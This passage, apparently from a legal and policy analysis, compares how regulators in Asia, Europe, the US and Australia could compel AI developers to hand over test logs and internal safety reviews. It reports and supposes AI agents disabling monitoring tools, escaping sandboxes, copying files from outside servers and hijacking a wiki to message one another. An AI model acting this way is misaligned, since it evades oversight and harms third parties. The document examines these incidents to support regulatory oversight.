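Korean lawmakers have proposed changes that would fit those incidents better. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counts nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. A bill from Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party would let the state designate and supervise models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party proposed a bill that would require companies to define in advance what an AI agent may do and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. An investigator could then compare the agent's logs with its written limits.

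The government seems to prefer a narrower approach. In November it adopted a framework for AI legislation that relies first on the AI Basic Act and existing laws, with separate laws to fill gaps in areas such as defence and security, according to 서울신문's *AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비* (2026). Ten days later, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reported criticism that the Act leaves it unclear who is responsible when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident.

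### China: disclosure before launch

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online censorship, is the main regulator. The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a safety assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, this requirement covers almost any public chatbot.

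The registration file for a large model includes the assessment report, the rules workers followed when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The CAC had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. Officials also test models themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024, citing people at Chinese AI companies, that CAC staff had visited a developer's offices to put questions to its model and that approval could take months.

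After a service launches, Chinese authorities can inspect it under Article 19. Unlike South Korea's ministry, they don't have to suspect a violation first. The provider must explain the source, size and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work, and give inspectors any technical help and data they need. The inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential. If no other law sets a penalty for a violation, the authorities can warn the provider, order it to correct the problem and, if it refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service. For a company that depends on the Chinese market, suspension would be far more damaging than a Korean fine.

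These powers reach deep into training data but mainly serve to control content. A technical document from February 2024 set out how to carry out the safety assessment and listed 31 risks. They included inciting people to overthrow the state, spreading false information, discrimination, and infringing privacy or copyright. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025 and kept the same focus. The 2024 document set these minimum results:

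| What the provider checks | Minimum result |
|---|---|
| At least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, read by people | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to at least 1,000 questions covering the listed risks | 90% acceptable |
| Questions that the model should refuse | 95% refused |

A model that can break into a company's servers could pass all these checks. The 2024 document mentioned longer-term dangers, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make a biological weapon, but set no test for them. Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, discusses loss of control and weapons in more detail but is not binding. Article 19 does not mention dangerous-capability tests, but inspectors might still obtain one under it if they could show that the test helped explain how the algorithm worked.

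Chinese police and state security bodies have a broader power. Article 35 of the Data Security Law requires organisations to cooperate when these bodies need data to protect national security or investigate a crime. A company that refuses can be fined up to 500,000 yuan, and its responsible staff up to 100,000 yuan each. The authorities could use this power to obtain a developer's test logs. The public would be unlikely to hear about it, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence of how often they use it.

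### A failed test of an unreleased model

Suppose a developer is testing the hacking ability of a model it has not released. The model switches off its monitoring tool and copies files from a server it was supposed to leave alone. Staff stop the test, nobody outside the company notices, and an employee later tells the government.

Japan's government could ask about the test straight away. The Act covers research and development as well as use, so the company could not easily argue, as OpenAI might in Europe, that the law does not apply to a model in testing. But the government would receive only what the company chose to provide.

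South Korea's ministry could treat the employee's tip as a report, but would need to suspect a breach of one of the listed duties. Failing a safety test is not a breach, since Article 32 requires companies to look for such problems. The ministry would have a better case if the company had ignored the result or left it out of its submission. The company could reply that the Act defines a developer as someone who develops and provides AI, and that it had not provided this model to anyone. The ministry could answer that Article 32 covers the whole life of a system. No court appears to have ruled on this question.

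In China, the Interim Measures exclude research that a company does not offer to the domestic public, so the CAC could not use Article 19 to demand the test log. If the company later wanted to release the model, it would have to submit a safety assessment, but the standard list of content risks would not require it to mention the failed test. Rules in force since November 2025 also require network operators to report serious cyber incidents, in most cases within four hours. These rules are designed mainly for the operator whose network suffers the incident, and a contained test that did little damage might not be serious enough to report.

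| | Japan | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of the failed test | Whatever the company volunteers | Documents and an inspection, if the ministry suspects a breach of Article 32 | None under the Interim Measures; possibly test logs under the Data Security Law |
| Records after release | The same | The risk assessment and incident response system, if Article 32 applies | Training data, labelling rules and algorithms |
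| Result of a refusal | Possible publicity | No specific fine for refusing; up to 30 million won for ignoring a corrective order | Suspension of the service, or a fine under the Data Security Law |

The three countries also treat foreign developers differently. Japan's Act has no special rule for them, and the government approached OpenAI and X much as it might have approached a Japanese company. South Korea's Act applies to conduct abroad that affects its market or users. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least one million daily Korean users. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google met the criteria. The representative submits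 the results that Article 32 requires, but the logs behind them would usually remain abroad, where Korean officials cannot inspect them.

South Korea can also pressure a foreign company by restricting its market access. In February 2025 the country's data protection authority announced that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea while the authority examined possible privacy violations. The authority acted under data protection law, a year before the AI Basic Act took effect.

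China's Interim Measures let the CAC have a foreign service blocked for breaking Chinese rules, but give the CAC no practical way to make a company with no business in China produce its records. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there.

Chinese law can also stop information from leaving the country. Article 36 of the Data Security Law prohibits organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If the European Commission counts as such a body, the Chinese developers that received its requests in August may have needed that approval to send it any records stored in China.

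## How far the powers reach into evaluation data and internal safety records

Suppose a developer in California tests the hacking ability of an unreleased model on 15 January 2027, and an external evaluator runs part of the test from its own offices nearby. An agent leaves the sandbox and copies files from a software company's server in Dublin. The files include the names and email addresses of customers, some in Britain. The developer already sells other models in Europe and Asia.

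An investigator would want the developer's internal review and the raw logs of the agent's commands, chain of thought and network traffic. The developer holds most of the logs, while the evaluator has the test tasks, its own copy of the commands and its emails with the developer. In the review, the developer's engineers explain what failed and who had seen earlier warnings. The table assumes that neither company volunteers anything and that Australia and the US Congress have passed no new law.

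| Authority and power | From the developer | From the evaluator | Penalty for refusing | Must the model be on the market? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, civil investigative demand | Logs and review | Its records | Court order, then contempt | No, but the FTC must be investigating a possible unfair or deceptive practice |
| State attorneys general, consumer law | Logs and review | Its records, in most states | Court order, then contempt | No, but there must be a link to consumers |
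| US federal grand jury, subpoena | Logs and review | Its records | Contempt | No, but the jury must be investigating a possible crime |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | A short report, if the incident qualifies | Nothing | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat in New York and Illinois | No |
| European Commission, request for information | Logs and review, if necessary to check its duties | Nothing | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Disputed |
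| European Commission, evaluation | Access to the model | Nothing | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Disputed |
| Data protection authorities in the EU and UK | Records about the copied personal data | The same, if the law covers its part in the test | Up to 4% of turnover, or €20 million (£17.5 million in the UK) | No |
| Ofcom, information notice | Nothing, because the test was private | Nothing | None | The law covers online services, not models |
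| Australia's ACCC, section 155 notice | Logs and review, if it suspects a breach of consumer law | Its records, on the same condition | A fine or up to two years in prison | No |
| Japan, request for cooperation | Nothing | Nothing | None | No |
| South Korea, Article 40 | Documents, if the ministry suspects a breach | Probably nothing | Up to 30 million won for ignoring a later order | Disputed |
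| China, Data Security Law | Nothing, if it has no business in China | Nothing | None in practice | No |
| CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | Nothing | None | No |

American authorities can seek information from both companies, but they have to connect a break-in at a Dublin software company to American consumers or to a crime. The European Commission has a law about AI models, but it cannot send the evaluator a request for information. That gap would matter most if the agent had escaped from the evaluator's own sandbox. According to Punto Informatico, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the EU's scientific panel in October that independent evaluators had also lost control of agents.

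An evaluator that has tested a developer's model could volunteer its notes to the European Commission. But if the Commission later moved to fine the developer, the developer's outside lawyers could normally read those notes. The Commission's implementing regulation treats anyone who volunteers documents as having agreed to this. An evaluator that needs the developer's permission for its next test might therefore volunteer nothing.

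### A model that never reaches the market

According to recital 97, quoted in *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024), the AI Act's exclusion for research and testing ends when the company places the model on the market. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil, concludes that the Act generally does not cover a model used only inside the company, unless the model is essential for providing a product or service or affects the rights of individuals.

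Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out four readings of Article 2 that would cover models a developer uses only internally, and tests them against the exception for scientific research. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that an in-house model is outside the Act. If the developer's engineers were already using the new model to write code for a commercial product, the Commission could argue that the model was essential to that product. The Commission might therefore be wise to ask how staff used the model before asking about the escape.

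The Commission has said that duties to manage systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Soares also quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, who points out that the Act is product legislation built around the moment of sale. A Commission official has separately said that the rules do not apply during testing unless the model escapes and affects the EU market.

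These positions are compatible if the developer eventually releases the model. If it launches the model in the EU in April 2027, the Commission can ask for the January logs as evidence of how the developer assessed the risks. If the developer cancels the launch because the test results alarmed it, it has a much better argument for withholding the logs. The Commission could then find it hardest to investigate the models that developers considered too dangerous to release.

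The AI Office must wait until August 2027 to use its full powers over models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### Legal privilege and reviews run by lawyers

In the United States, legal privilege covers advice from in-house lawyers as well as outside firms. The leading case is *Upjohn* (1981). The general counsel of a drug company had sent managers questionnaires about payments to foreign officials, and the Supreme Court ruled that the company did not have to give the answers to the tax authorities. The authorities could still ask the managers about the payments, because privilege protects what a client tells a lawyer, not the underlying facts. A developer therefore can't make its raw logs privileged by emailing them to its lawyers.

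The internal review is harder to classify. American law also protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit, and companies have tried to use this protection for data breach reports. After hackers stole customers' data from the bank Capital One in 2019, its outside law firm had the security company Mandiant investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to disclose the report, concluding that the bank would have wanted much the same report even without a lawsuit. The bank already had a similar contract with Mandiant and had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

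In 2015 a court let the retailer Target withhold most of the material from an investigation of its data breach that was meant to inform its lawyers, because Target had run a separate, ordinary investigation as well. An AI developer could do the same by having engineers write a technical review while a separate team advises counsel. A regulator would get the technical review but might miss the frankest discussion of who ignored a warning, which could be in the lawyers' file.

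EU competition law protects much less. In 2003, Commission officials searching offices in Manchester found two emails between a manager at Akcros Chemicals and an in-house lawyer at its parent company, Akzo Nobel. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the Court of Justice ruled that the emails were not privileged, even though the lawyer belonged to the Dutch bar, because an employee depends on the employer and cannot be as independent as an outside lawyer. Under *AM&S* (1982), the outside lawyer must also be entitled to practise in Europe, so strictly speaking a San Francisco law firm's advice is not covered.

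The implementing regulation under the AI Act contains no rule on legal privilege. If a developer refused to hand over a lawyer's memo, the courts would probably start from the competition case *Akzo Nobel*, because the protection it recognises comes from general rights of defence. They might extend that protection, since the Court of Justice ruled in a 2024 tax case that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects a lawyer's advice in any field of law. The next table assumes that the competition cases apply.

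| Record | FTC | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | Developer must produce them | Developer must produce them |
| Engineers' ordinary review | Developer must produce it | Developer must produce it |
| In-house lawyer's advice on liability | Developer may withhold it | Developer must produce it |
| Advice from a San Francisco law firm | Developer may withhold it | Developer must probably produce it, unless the lawyers are qualified in Europe |
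| Advice from a Brussels law firm on its defence | Developer may withhold it | Developer may withhold it |

The difference creates a risk for a developer that wants to cooperate. If it voluntarily gave the in-house lawyer's advice to the Commission, most American courts would find that it had given up the privilege, and state attorneys general or private plaintiffs could then demand the advice. It would be more likely to keep the privilege if it objected first and complied only under threat of a fine. A careful developer might therefore refuse a request it would otherwise have answered.

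Lawyers can also discourage a company from writing down what went wrong. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with cyberattacks, including lawyers, insurers and investigators, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, restricted who could read the findings, and sometimes asked for no written report at all. If lawyers did the same at an AI developer after a sandbox failed, the engineers building its replacement might never learn exactly what happened.

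### Self-incrimination

In the United States, employees have a right to silence but companies do not. The Supreme Court held in *Braswell* (1988) that an employee who keeps a company's records must produce them even if they incriminate the employee. For example, an engineer who had ignored an alert could decline to testify about it, but the developer would still have to produce the engineer's messages.

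The European rule comes from *Orkem* (1989). The Commission was investigating price-fixing among plastics producers and ordered the French company Orkem to answer questions. The Court of Justice ruled that a company must supply existing documents and answer factual questions, even if this helps to prove its guilt, but the Commission cannot make it admit the offence. The Commission could therefore ask when the producers had met and who had attended, but not what measures Orkem had agreed with them to keep prices up, because any answer would have admitted an agreement.

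If the same rule applies under the AI Act, the developer would have to say when its monitoring tool raised an alert and who received it. It could refuse to say why it had failed to reduce a systemic risk, because answering would mean admitting a breach. It is less clear whether the developer could refuse to explain why staff let the test continue. The Commission could avoid that dispute by asking for the messages staff exchanged at the time.

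Individuals have more protection in the EU. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that a man whom Italy's financial regulator suspected of insider dealing could stay silent if his answers might expose him to punitive sanctions. This right has little effect on requests under Article 91, which go only to the company.

English law also lets companies claim the privilege against self-incrimination, but Parliament can remove it by statute. When Parliament does so, it usually limits how prosecutors can use the compelled answers, as with Ofcom's interviews. The European Court of Human Rights influenced this practice in *Saunders* (1996). Government inspectors had compelled Ernest Saunders, the former head of Guinness, to answer questions, and the court ruled that prosecutors made his trial unfair by using the transcripts. The ruling did not protect documents that already existed.

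Raw logs are therefore among the easiest evidence for a regulator to demand in all three systems. The agent's logs already exist, and employees can produce them without confessing to anything.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Logs of a hacking test can do harm if they leak, because they might contain a working attack on an unpatched flaw, passwords the agent stole, or details of how the developer trains its models. The main questions are who else will see the logs and how securely the regulator will keep them.

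Under the Commission's implementing regulation, a company may have to identify its business secrets document by document and supply redacted copies. If it doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. Independent experts who evaluate a model must keep what they learn secret and maintain proper security throughout their appointment, and the Commission can dismiss any who fail to protect confidential information.

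Under the regulation, companies must normally send documents digitally, and a file that contains "viruses, malware or other threats" counts as not received. This could cause trouble for anyone submitting raw logs, because the complete record of a hacking agent may well include the malicious code it wrote. The Commission must tell the sender about the problem and allow time to correct it, but removing the code could remove the best evidence of what the agent did. The Commission and the sender would do better to agree on a safe transfer method beforehand.

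Regulators can also share material with one another. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that protects it. The US SAFE WEB Act, which is due to expire in September 2027, lets the FTC share material obtained through its demands with foreign agencies investigating similar consumer offences, provided they keep it confidential. This could partly solve the Commission's difficulty with evaluators, because the FTC could demand an evaluator's records and pass them on. But the foreign investigation must resemble one the FTC could conduct, and an investigation into a breach of the AI Act's duties on systemic risk might not.

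Every additional copy of sensitive material gives thieves another target. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system in which CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, kept security assessments of chemical plants. The agency found no evidence that the hackers had taken data. An agency holding a frontier model's weights would attract much more determined attackers. A regulator can reduce the danger by examining the most sensitive material on the developer's premises. The Commission can demand access to the infrastructure that runs a model without taking a copy of the weights.

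### Missing logs and unnoticed incidents

A regulator can obtain a log only if someone kept it. None of the American frontier laws requires a developer to keep the raw logs of every test. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to keep information about serious incidents for at least five years, but a company that has not noticed an incident will not know which logs to keep. Once its rules for high-risk AI products apply, the AI Act will require logs from those products to be kept for at least six months, but that duty will not cover an unreleased research model.

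If the developer in the example deletes test logs after 90 days, the January logs will disappear on 15 April 2027. The Commission's implementing regulation gives it five years from the conduct to impose a fine, so it could act until January 2032. A request for information restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years in total. The Commission could therefore have very little evidence for a case that it still has years to bring.

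An order to preserve records can stop a company from deleting them, but only if it arrives in time. American companies must preserve relevant records once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, even without an order. If electronic records are lost through carelessness, a federal judge can limit the damage to the other side's case. The judge can also tell a jury to assume that the records were unfavourable, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. Routine deletion before anyone has noticed an incident would usually carry no penalty.

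Preserving records can also intrude on privacy. In May 2025 a federal judge in the copyright case against OpenAI ordered it to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and the obligation to save new conversations ended that September. The logs of a closed test contain far less about the public, so a preservation order for them would be easier to justify. The regulator would also have to send an order to any outside evaluator, because confidentiality contracts often require outside parties to return or destroy a client's data when the work ends.

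A developer that keeps its logs can later find incidents that nobody noticed at the time. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A company that had deleted such records might have truthfully told a regulator that it knew of no incidents.

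Developers may also know about an event without treating it as a reportable incident. In spring 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI handled this as misalignment, but followed a standard security procedure after the Hugging Face attack. A regulator that asked OpenAI only for its security incident files might therefore have missed the wiki takeover. The takeover also does not clearly fit any of the Code's reporting categories.

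OpenAI eventually filed a report with the EU about the hijacked German wiki. The Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported it promptly. Soares reports that the Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report the AI Act required after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

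A regulator can ask a company to search its data for particular behaviour instead of relying on the company's labels. For example, it could demand a list of every test since January in which an agent connected to an outside server, which would make the company look for incidents it had missed. Victims are another source, because their servers keep separate logs. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the Code's instructions for signatories to monitor the media, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a way to report incidents to them.

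### Italy's request to DeepSeek

All these powers are weaker against a company that denies the regulator's authority. On 28 January 2025, days after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent it a request for information. The Garante asked what personal data DeepSeek collected, where it came from, what the company used to train its AI system, and whether it stored the data in China (Garante Privacy, *IA*, 2025). DeepSeek had 20 days to answer.

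DeepSeek replied within two days that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, had removed its app from Italian app stores, and was not subject to EU data protection law. The Garante called the reply wholly insufficient, according to Garante Privacy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It found that people in Italy could still use the service through DeepSeek's website, and concluded that EU law did apply. On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the text of the order, lists the inadequate reply as a breach of the duty to cooperate with the authority and warns of criminal penalties and fines for ignoring the ban.

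DeepSeek only partly complied. Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that new users could not download the app, but existing users could still use it and the website still worked. DeepSeek had no office in Italy for the Garante to inspect, and the Garante had no practical way to seize records in China. Its block could make the service harder to use in Italy but did not produce the answers it had asked for. DeepSeek had also published R1's weights, so other companies could offer the model without its help.

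Another Italian regulator, the competition authority, later got further with a narrower investigation into whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could give false answers. It closed the case in December 2025 after DeepSeek promised warnings in Italian and work to reduce the errors, according to Mondaq's *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence*. DeepSeek had to report on its progress within 120 days or risk a reopened investigation and a fine of up to €10 million. In The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026), Fang Liang of the consultancy Concordia AI says that the interface changes were relatively easy but the technical improvements were harder to guarantee. DeepSeek had apparently decided by then that the Italian market was worth some cooperation, at least with a regulator that wanted user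 warnings rather than information about its training data.

The Californian developer in the example could not plausibly claim to be absent from Europe, because it sells other models there and needs a representative in the EU. But it could argue, as DeepSeek did, that the law does not cover what it is doing. The Commission could then act on its own reading of the law, as the Garante did, and leave the developer to challenge it in court. The Commission could probably only impose a fine, because it can keep a model off the market by interim order only if there is an urgent risk of serious harm, which an unanswered letter would not prove.

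### Whether compulsion makes developers less candid

A developer that expects a regulator to read its test results can respond by running fewer difficult tests, writing vaguer reviews or giving evaluators less access. The possible FTC demand to METR illustrates the risk to evaluators' access. These responses are plausible, and the research on cyberattacks suggests that lawyers discourage frank written reports, but there is little direct evidence about AI developers. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their hacking incidents before making them public in July, when the Commission could not yet fine them. But OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident in May, so the absence of penalties did not reliably make developers candid.

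Aviation has much longer experience with this problem. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach instructions six weeks earlier and narrowly survived, but their airline warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting system the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976.

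NASA removes names before it shares the reports. The FAA does not use them to punish pilots, except when they concern accidents or crimes, and it usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports. The National Transportation Safety Board separately investigates accidents and can subpoena evidence. Its conclusions about the cause of a crash are not admissible in lawsuits for damages, though the facts it gathers can be.

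A 2001 Danish law required air traffic controllers to report safety incidents, but kept their reports confidential and protected them from punishment for what they reported. Reports rose from about 15 a year to 980 in the first year. Because the duty and the protections took effect together, the figures don't separate their effects, but the increase shows that a legal duty need not discourage people from reporting.

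The comparison with aviation has a serious weakness. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. Anyone familiar with the industry could probably identify the developer in an anonymous account of 1,200 agents using a software server as a message board. Pilots also report their own mistakes, while an AI developer reports as a company and has to consider investors and possible lawsuits. Protection for individual engineers may therefore be easier to copy than anonymity for developers.

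A safe harbour, which protects companies that report from some penalties, works best if it covers the report but leaves the underlying logs available to investigators. A developer could then describe its mistakes without the report being used to prosecute it, but could not keep the evidence from investigators by reporting it first. The Australian committee's proposal is close to this. The American guidance on limiting liability may be more generous, but the government has not published its terms.

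A duty to keep records would also mean developers gain less by writing little down. If the law required timestamped logs that agents could not alter, a developer that wrote a vague review would still have to preserve the evidence of what happened. Staff could discuss the incident by phone to avoid putting their opinions in writing, so an investigator might still need interviews to find out why they let a test continue.

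Regulators can have routine access to a company's records without waiting for an incident, as they do in banking. American bank examiners read internal documents throughout the year and keep what they learn confidential. Since 2006, federal law has also let banks give privileged documents to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else. A similar rule for AI developers would remove one of their main reasons for refusing to share a lawyer's analysis of an incident.

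Banks must also report suspicious transactions, and the law protects them from customers' lawsuits when they do. They filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 financial year, partly because a bank risks a penalty for missing a suspicious transaction but rarely for reporting a harmless one. A developer running hundreds of thousands of tests could overwhelm a small regulator if it were similarly cautious and reported every odd connection. Access also does not ensure that supervisors act in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's examiners had 31 unresolved warnings against it, about three times the average for similar banks.
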